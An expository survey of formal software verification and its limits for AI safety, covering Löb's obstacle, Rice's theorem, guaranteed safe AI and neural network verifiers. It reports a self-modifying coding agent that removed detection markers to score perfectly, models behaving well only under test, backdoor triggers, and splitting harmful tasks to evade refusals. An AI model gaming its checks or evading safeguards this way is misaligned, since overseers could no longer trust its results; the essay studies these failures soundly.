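In 2012 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a program called HACMS that tested verified software against professional hackers. At the start, the hackers easily took control of an ordinary quadcopter. After researchers rebuilt its software, the hackers could not get in, even with the source code and six weeks to work. In a later trial on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, seL4 separated the parts of an onboard computer. The hackers began with control of one part but could not break out of it or disturb the flight.

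These results are impressive but hard to attribute to the proofs alone. The researchers had also divided the software into isolated parts and written much of it in languages that prevent memory errors, and nobody ran the same trial without the proofs. The hackers also had limited time.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a more thorough test. They studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree even when messages get lost. They reviewed the code and ran tests, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, lost data or returned wrong results.

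None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the operating system and the network. In one system, a client could insert an extra command by formatting a request in a certain way. In another, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but real networks sometimes do. Three bugs were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof allowed repeats. The last two bugs were in the verification tools, which could report success after the program that searches for proofs had crashed.

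### Errors in the specification, the assumptions and the tools

Specification errors are the hardest to find by formal means, because a proof can only check a program against its written specification. VIPER's missing reset behavior and the repeated requests were both errors of this kind, and in each case someone had to notice that the specification left out a requirement.

Wrong assumptions about the machine caused more of the known faults, at least if the machine includes the operating system and the network. These faults include CompCert's oversized number and the eleven bugs in the connecting layers. Another example involves Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. It lets a program work out the contents of protected memory by timing its own operations. The hardware model behind the seL4 proofs did not include such timing effects. The proofs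 remained valid, but the kernel's developers had to add a defense for the affected processors.

Errors in the tools are rarer. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, regards them as a limit in principle, because whatever checks a proof needs checking too, and so on without end. That is true, but a small proof-checking kernel leaves much less to doubt than the program it checks. The two tool bugs that Fonseca's group found were in the software that ran the prover and reported its results, not in such a kernel.

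These faults came from the developers' choice of which statements to prove and from false premises. Gödel's theorems played no part in them, because the axioms were strong enough to prove what the developers wanted.

### Which objections survived

De Millo and colleagues were wrong about their central claim. Hardly anyone will read the whole seL4 proof, but Isabelle checks every step, and people who want to know what it establishes can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions. The seL4 team completed its verification with about 23 lines of proof for each line of program, compared with about 67 for the imaginary verifier De Millo and colleagues described. De Millo and colleagues also thought that no community could form around such proofs. By 2020 there was enough work on building and maintaining them for a long survey, *QED at Large* (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, 2020), and the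 seL4 developers have kept updating their proof as the kernel changes.

The critics of 1979 were closer to the truth about the labor required. The seL4 proof took twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would take some 23,000 person-years, although language models that write proofs are now reducing the labor.

Their argument about the informal step from a requirement to a specification still stands. Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, a review of a later book by MacKenzie, also says that their paper "still rings true" about the changeable specifications of real software. The reviewer dismisses Fetzer's criticism as "philosophers dancing on pinheads". That is unfair, because wrong assumptions about the machine caused most of the bugs in the 2017 study. Fetzer was right that no proof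 can rule out such errors, but people can look for them. Fonseca's group built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

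## Gödel's and Rice's theorems applied to AI systems

Gödel's theorems rarely trouble engineers who verify fixed programs, but they became a problem for AI safety researchers who imagined a machine that rewrites itself and has to decide which new versions to trust. More recently, several authors have combined Gödel's theorems with Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about programs to argue that nobody can verify the safety of a general AI system.

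### Why an agent cannot prove that its successor is safe

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a paper about agents that build their own successors. They wanted an agent's desirable properties to "tile", meaning that each agent would pass them on to its successor.

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a chemical plant. It performs an action b only if a formal system T proves Safe(b), the statement that b is safe. The agent now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent first has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. With □ for "T proves", as before, the argument would be:

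1. If the successor performs b, then □Safe(b).
2. □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. If the successor performs b, then Safe(b).

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only for actions it can already prove safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

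The agent could still approve a successor by working out in advance everything the successor might do and proving each action safe, but it would then gain little from having a more intelligent successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to be able to trust successors whose choices they cannot predict, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

One way around this obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T with the added axioms □A → A for every statement A. An agent that uses T₁ can prove line 2, so it can build a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve agents whose system T can prove reliable, which must be weaker than T. If the first agent starts with a hundred layers of added axioms, its descendants are back at T after a hundred generations. Extending the layers along the infinite ordinals only delays this, because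 each generation has to move to a smaller ordinal and, as in Gentzen's countdown, every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The last agents would therefore have the weakest logic, even though they ought to be the most capable.

The procrastination paradox shows that complete trust would also be dangerous. An agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button, and each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version. If T could prove its own proofs reliable, today's agent could reason that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that someone eventually presses the button, conclude that someone will, and leave the button alone. If every later version does the same, nobody ever presses it.

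Designers can avoid the obstacle by keeping one fixed proof checker outside all the versions and requiring its approval before any version acts. People then assume that T is sound, as mathlib's users do with Lean's logic, and no agent has to prove it. However, the agents can never replace T or the checker, even with something better.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proofs, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost perfectly. Let P assign a probability to every statement in a language that can also express statements about P. Their reflection principle requires that if a < P(A) < b for fractions a and b, then P assigns probability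 1 to the statement that a < P(A) < b.

This principle is consistent even with self-referential statements. Let H be the statement that P(H) is less than 1/2. If P(H) were less than 1/2, P would give probability 1 to that fact, which is H itself, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were more than 1/2, P would give probability 1 to that fact, which contradicts H, so P(H) would be 0. P(H) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The principle then requires P to be certain that P(H) is within any given margin of 1/2, but does not require it to be certain whether P(H) is below 1/2, so no contradiction follows. However, the proof only establishes that such probabilities exist, and no program can calculate them.

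In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that such a strategy could detect, a trader could profit from the error forever.

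For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches one dollar as the day number n increases, even if checking all those proofs by day n would be infeasible. The price of the unrestricted statement that arithmetic is consistent settles somewhere between zero and one dollar. Confidence in arithmetic thus grows with experience, much as it does among mathematicians. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the prices may be badly wrong on any particular day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. An agent that relied on it might eventually have well-founded confidence in a successor, but would not have a certificate of the successor's safety.

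Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda, listed logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors among its problems. MIRI later gave up this work, mainly because it expected to run out of time, although Löb's theorem had also blocked one approach. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left that year.

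Some of the research continues elsewhere, with Demski and colleagues sketching tiling results for updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In their example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, the agent should not pay once the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent that follows one of those theories would want to rewrite itself. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to change.

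In the simplest version of their result, the agent chooses its plan for every situation at once, so it has no later decisions to trust. In another version, the agent decides case by case, but trust follows from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They present both versions as preliminary and say that tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice.

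### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a self-rewriting machine, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own code and the utility it should maximize. Part of it searches for proofs while it runs, and it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will yield more expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. It may also replace the proof searcher. But Löb's theorem is an obstacle if the machine has to show that a new version's proofs will be reliable and both versions use the same axioms.

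A more ordinary difficulty is that useful changes to a program rarely come with a proof that they are useful. For example, nobody can prove from axioms that a new editing tool will help a language model fix bugs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible implementation was found until capable language-model agents appeared, and the later systems it describes dropped the proof requirement.

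The best-known of these is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It begins with a coding agent made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. The agent modifies this code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. An archive keeps versions that still work, even mediocre ones, because they may lead to better versions several steps later. In the main experiment, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

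The procedure for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed, but later systems have relaxed this too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, one of them, Hyperagents, can also edit its procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole lineage is.

These systems improved because they did not need to wait for proofs, but they are only as trustworthy as their tests. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers wanted to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect these reports. Requiring a proof that each change raised the score would not have prevented this, because the change did raise the score.

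### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it answers every question, rather than properties of its code, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm R did this for some property. Let L be a program that runs forever without outputting anything. We can assume that L lacks the property, since otherwise we could use the opposite property. Choose a program G that has the property. For any program P and input w, we can write a program N that runs P on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever G does.

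If P halts on w, N behaves like G and has the property. If P never halts on w, N never gets any further, so it behaves like L and lacks the property. We could therefore apply R to N to decide whether P halts on w, but Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in every case.

### Safe programs that no certifier covers

In 2026 several authors drew conclusions from this for AI. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant submits and decides whether it may run. He makes three assumptions:

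- The programs are in a language that can express every computation, and they have no time limit.
- The rules concern only what an observer sees a program do.
- Every verdict needs a finite certificate that a machine can check.

Running a program long enough will expose any violation of the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", but no sound certification method can certify every program that obeys the rule. For any such method, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the method certified this program, the program would break the rule, so a sound method never certifies it. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation. It is safe but the method cannot certify it, much as Gödel's sentence G is true but unprovable in its system. The program need not be much longer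 than the certifier. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, the extra code came to fewer than 950 characters.

A less contrived example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Two other rules are that published output must never depend on a secret and that a program must always answer eventually. For these rules, no method can confirm every violation either.

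Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply similar arguments to a language model connected to a device that runs any program it requests. They count a run as unsafe if the model requests a program from a dangerous class, and they assume that this class contains every program that behaves exactly like one of its members. An agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether such an agent will do harm on a given input requires solving the halting problem. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools does not remove the difficulty if the list includes an interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

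Limits on time and memory make these questions decidable in principle, provided that one can also decide which programs are dangerous. Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst cases. Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion with a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If programs may run for an hour, a gatekeeper that is always right needs roughly an hour for some of them, so running those programs in isolation would take about as long.

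### Claims about self-modification and complexity

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. His theorem considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version, and it makes these assumptions:

- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as violating the safety property, and its next version violates the property too.
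- At least one program that has the property has a next version that lacks it.

According to the theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. The second assumption fits a requirement such as "always answers" but not "never does harm", because a program that does nothing does no harm. The third excludes any rewriting rule that never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, which is the kind of rule a careful designer would look for.

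The three assumptions do not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. Consider a program that answers every question with 1 and rewrites itself each night to answer with the next number. Its behavior never stops changing, but we can easily prove that it will always answer. The rewriting rule can also satisfy all three assumptions. For example, suppose the new version adds one to the old answer to a question if the old version gave the same answer to question 0, and otherwise gives no answer. Under this rule, a program that answers each question with that question's number would afterward answer only question 0, but the program we started with would still answer every question.

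He also formalizes the regress of verifiers that Yampolskiy described, arguing that a supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, which needs its own supervisor. Yet Lean's kernel can check a proof about a program of any complexity without being intelligent or modifying itself. Another of his theorems is that any scheme that observes a system on finitely many inputs can miss misbehavior on the rest. This limit applies to testing, but not to proofs based on the code, such as the one for the three-line exchange program.

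The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses this measure to derive a limit on verification. He encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string, and considers a sound formal system whose proofs a program can list. He proves that for all sufficiently large n, the formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) is greater than n". If it could, a program could search the proofs for the first such statement and print its x. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

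Hasan infers from this that no formal verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. He also assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, so that some of them are very complex. But his theorem only rules out proving that a string is complex, which a verifier doesn't need to do. Suppose the policy is that the output must end in 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, and most of those are about as complex as strings of their length can be, yet checking the last digit settles every case. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, and a verifier whose own system accepts such proofs can certify cases of any complexity.

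### What a designer can choose

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but as Kang and Kim pointed out, it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The C language can express more or less any computation, so no algorithm can determine which C programs have a property such as never writing past the end of a table. The seL4 team nevertheless proved that their kernel has this property. They wrote the kernel with the proof in mind and could have changed any code they were unable to verify.

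A verifier can therefore be sound without being complete. It never accepts an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones, including programs like the one that searches for its own certificate. Linux has such a verifier for eBPF, a format for small programs that users load into the kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe, and programmers have to rewrite code it rejects. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF and says he does not consider gatekeeping hopeless. In his account, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden, but the list can leave out other safe programs.

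How much this limitation matters in practice depends on how many useful programs the verifier rejects. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and they classified 98.2 percent as safe or unsafe, with no errors. A cruder rule did much worse on small abstract machines. It approved only machines with no forbidden operation, which covered 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. These are toy examples, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for capable AI systems. That figure matters more to the case for provably safe AI than the existence of a few safe programs that no verifier accepts.

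### Systems that come from training

The reply is weaker for a neural network, because no one designed its inner workings to make a proof possible. Training adjusts billions of numbers to improve a score, but it does not supply an invariant. If a proof fails, engineers cannot simply rewrite the part that caused the failure, as they can with a kernel.

Franco and Gershenson point out that a language model with fixed numerical precision performs a bounded computation each time it produces the next piece of text. An exhaustive check could in principle settle any precise question about that single pass, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The theorem applies once the model can use unlimited external memory or run arbitrary programs. In practice the memory and the programs are both finite, so the main obstacles are the amount of computation that checking requires and the lack of structure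 that would allow a shorter proof.

Training also makes the unusual cases in these theorems more relevant. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But a program written to defeat a particular test can wait until the test is over before doing anything unsafe. Developers who train a system until it passes a test may be selecting for such behavior without meaning to, as with the agent that removed the markers. The verifier's soundness therefore matters greatly, because a program that exploits a flawed test can pass and do harm, but the most it can achieve by frustrating a sound verifier is its own rejection.

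It may be easier to prove things about a trained system's output than about the system itself. A model can submit a program with a proof, and a small checker can accept or reject the pair even if nobody understands the model. This works if people can specify what the program should do, but checking each output separately can miss harm that comes from combining outputs. Franco and Gershenson cite experiments in which language models refused 88 to 96 percent of harmful tasks when asked for the whole task, but only about 6 to 17 percent of requests when the experimenters split the tasks into innocent-looking parts. They also describe a chatbot that persuades a person to do something dangerous. The person then acts on the output as an interpreter runs a program, so a proof that the output is safe would need a mathematical description of how people react to what they read.

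## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and how its guarantees are built

The two founding papers of guaranteed safe AI both try to avoid proving things about the inside of a large neural network. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want AI to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) would let the AI system stay as opaque as it is today, provided that a verifier approves what it does. Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 2024 paper's seventeen authors, but it promises much less than their own paper.

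### Proof as the only path, or as one end of a range

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They argue that even a system far more capable than any person cannot prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, and that people can check its proofs with simple tools. The checker for the formal system MetaMath, for example, is about 300 lines of Python. Checking proofs would therefore let us use programs from an AI system we do not trust.

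Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a proof that it will meet some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running it. They would require all powerful hardware to work this way, including machines other than computers. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and release it from drones. Under the plan, the design software, the graphics chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety, so the attack would fail at every stage.

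They write that a violation would be "provably physically impossible". This claim is too strong because, as Fetzer argued in 1988, a proof covers only a description of the hardware. The plan would also need every maker of powerful hardware to take part.

The 2024 paper also accepts guarantees weaker than proof. The weakest is an estimate of the risk that only approaches a true upper bound as the computer runs longer. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a mixture of methods, with tests that need few resources in use now and stronger guarantees under development. They expect partial successes, such as a reliable remote off switch for AI chips, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. They also concede there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee.

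### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without failing. It would take about three million failure-free miles to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The inference also holds only if driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Powerful AI systems are especially likely to change the conditions under which people tested them.

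Tests are even weaker if someone is trying to defeat them. A developer can plant a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger, and finding the backdoor without knowing the trigger can be as hard as breaking a code. The proposal also raises the concern that models may behave well only during tests.

The paper supports its case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this with calculations based on tested materials and generous safety margins, so the example is a better argument for mathematical models than for formal proof.

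### Levels of world model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The following table shortens their descriptions.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator that came from training | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
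| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Random tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Logical formulas in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
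| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
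| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. A high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another, because even a short, readable proof about a black-box simulator depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

A world model also has to represent what its builders do not know. Sometimes they can assign probabilities, and when they cannot, the model can list possibilities, all of which the proof then has to cover. The paper suggests listing possibilities for human behavior, because an accurate model of a person would be about as complex as an AGI and just as hard to understand. But when the list is long, few safety guarantees may be provable. For example, if the list includes a warehouse worker leaping in front of a robot at any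 moment, the robot is provably safe only if it stands still.

### One guarantee worked out in full

Suppose that a controller keeps a machine part near its target position. Let x be the part's distance from the target in millimeters, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let x′ be the distance one second later. The controller halves the distance every second, while vibration adds a random amount w:

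x′ = 0.5x + w

In the world model, w has mean 0 and variance 0.01 whatever has happened before, so w² is 0.01 on average. The part starts with |x| ≤ 1 and breaks if |x| ≥ 10. The specification is that the probability of the part breaking within 100 seconds must be at most 2 percent.

The certificate is the function B(x) = x²/100, a kind of danger score. It has four properties:

- B is never negative.
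- At the start, x² is at most 1, so B is at most 0.01.
- When the part breaks, x² is at least 100, so B is at least 1.
- In one step, B rises by at most 0.0001 on average.

To check the last property, we expand (0.5x + w)² into 0.25x² + xw + w². The average of xw is 0 because w has mean 0 for every x, and the average of w² is 0.01. The average value of B after the step is therefore (0.25x² + 0.01)/100, which is at most x²/100 + 0.0001.

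We can bound the chance that the part breaks by tracking B plus 0.0001 for each step still to come, and stopping if the part breaks. This total starts at no more than 0.01 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.02. At each step, B rises by at most 0.0001 on average and the amount for remaining steps falls by 0.0001, so the total does not rise on average. Its final value is therefore at most 0.02 on average. That value is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the part breaks, so the probability of a break is no more than its average, which is at most 0.02, or 2 percent.

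B is a barrier certificate. A quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its present value, such as the gambler's fortune, is called a supermartingale. The argument is like the one for the elevator, where no step could break the invariant, but here the condition only has to hold on average.

Suppose engineers measured the vibration on a quiet day, and its variance is really 1. B can then rise by 0.01 per step, and the bound becomes 0.01 + 100 × 0.01, or 101 percent, which is useless. The original proof contains no mistake, because it showed only that the risk is at most 2 percent if the variance is 0.01.

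The part may still be safe. If w follows a bell curve with variance 1, the chance of a break within 100 seconds is less than one in a trillion. But suppose w is 0 in 99 percent of steps and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal chances. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, but if the part starts on target, the first jolt breaks it, and the chance of a jolt within 100 seconds is 63 percent. So no certificate can prove a bound below 63 percent without more information about the vibration than its mean and variance.

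Even with the right variance, the bound grows by one percentage point every 100 seconds and reaches 100 percent after 9,900 seconds. This is one reason to approve a system only for a limited period, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and to switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. They also want monitors to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, which in this case could mean measuring w during operation. Switching a system off can be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup.

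### Learned certificates and how to check them

Nobody can guess a function like x²/100 for a more complicated system, so Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train a neural network to serve as the certificate in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). The certificate guarantees that the system has at least a chosen probability of reaching a target region and avoiding an unsafe one, with no time limit. They can train the controller along with the certificate or certify an existing controller, and they tested the method on three control tasks.

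Training can make the conditions hold at the points it samples, but a proof needs them to hold at every point. One way to close this gap is to use a limit on how steep a function can be. Suppose a condition requires some function to stay below 0, its slope is never steeper than 2, and a checker evaluates it at points 0.01 apart. Any point in between is within 0.005 of a checked point, so the value there differs by at most 0.01. If the function is below −0.01 at every checked point, it is below 0 everywhere in between. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) instead calculates with whole intervals of inputs, for systems that change continuously, such as a pendulum balanced upright under random disturbances.

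If the check fails at some point, that point can be added to the training data. Nobody has to trust the training, just as users of LCF did not have to trust its search programs. But checking a neural network takes far more computation than checking x²/100. At 100 points per variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion points.

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers includes certificates of this sort. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. One set of problems contained twelve learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. A trained certificate can thus easily be false, and a checker can detect the error.

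Another set had 80 questions about whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. Two tools answered all of them, confirming stability in 68 cases. But the drone in these problems is a neural network trained to approximate a drone's motion, and the proofs don't establish that a real drone moves the same way.

### How large a network can be verified

The verifiers in the competition calculate bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), and outputs a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, adding their upper bounds gives 2, which is too high because a and b cannot both be positive. We can get a tighter bound by splitting the inputs at x = 0. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is a, which is at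 most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and the output is b, which is also at most 1.

Each such split fixes the behavior of one unit, so a network with n units may require 2ⁿ cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses tighter bounds that make many splits unnecessary and handles the rest on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Some of its results, according to Ladner and colleagues, were:

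| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Residual network for small images | 3.6 million | Same answer after small changes to all pixels | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 200 |
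| Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 each | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Filters for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 each | Same answer for a range of similar sentences | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, but the winner proved every property asked about it, including some that let only one pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder partly because they multiply computed values by each other. The designers of the transformer set had also removed the easy questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, in which VGG-16 was already the largest network.

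A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Its answers may be correct, but the designers had removed most questions with a counterexample, so this set is unlikely to reveal whether a tool wrongly reports proofs. On other sets, the organizers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or unsupported. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one such answer, including the winner, which had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers relied mostly on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to write it in two months.

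These tools usually do not provide a certificate when they report that a property holds, and the organizers describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. Until then, users have to trust the whole tool, whereas users of Lean only have to trust its kernel. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run on computers that round their results.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network correctly classified 83.5 percent of a standard set of small photographs. For 66 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified only 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Ordinary classifiers score above 95 percent on the same photographs.

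The results for language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word, or part of a word, when the numbers that represent the input text change very slightly. The method's answer was yes for 20 of 50 samples. To allow for errors in its approximations, the method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor. The researchers chose a factor of 2 because a smaller one had let wrong answers through, and they then found no wrong answers in 450 checks on two models. This evidence comes from testing, so the method does not yet give proofs in the sense of a level 9 verifier.

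Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tries this on very small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but there are more than a billion billion lists of ten numbers when each number has 64 possible values. If the network works by attending most to the largest number, a proof can cover many lists at once. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers turn their explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Better explanations give higher minimums and shorter proofs.

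The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. The explanation does not cover them, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each, and these worst cases add up. The paper suggests settling for estimates of typical behavior, but such estimates would not be guarantees.

All of this concerns the relation between a network's input and its output. Whether an output does harm depends on what happens next, so Dalrymple and colleagues also want a world model. They argue that the world model should be easier to understand than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays it well. A verifier given the rules can check each move without understanding how the program chose it. The comparison is fair for chess, but nobody has written down the rules for the world outside games.

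### Who can write a specification of harm

The sentence filters in the competition show how hard it is to specify even a modest requirement. One filter must recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. To state this formally, the designers generated paraphrases of each question, converted them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around them. A proof establishes that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the box may leave out phrasings that nobody generated and may include points that don't correspond to any sentence.

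Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with AI helping them check that nothing is missing. They would start with easier requirements than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as "nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials". Even this requirement is incomplete, because a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

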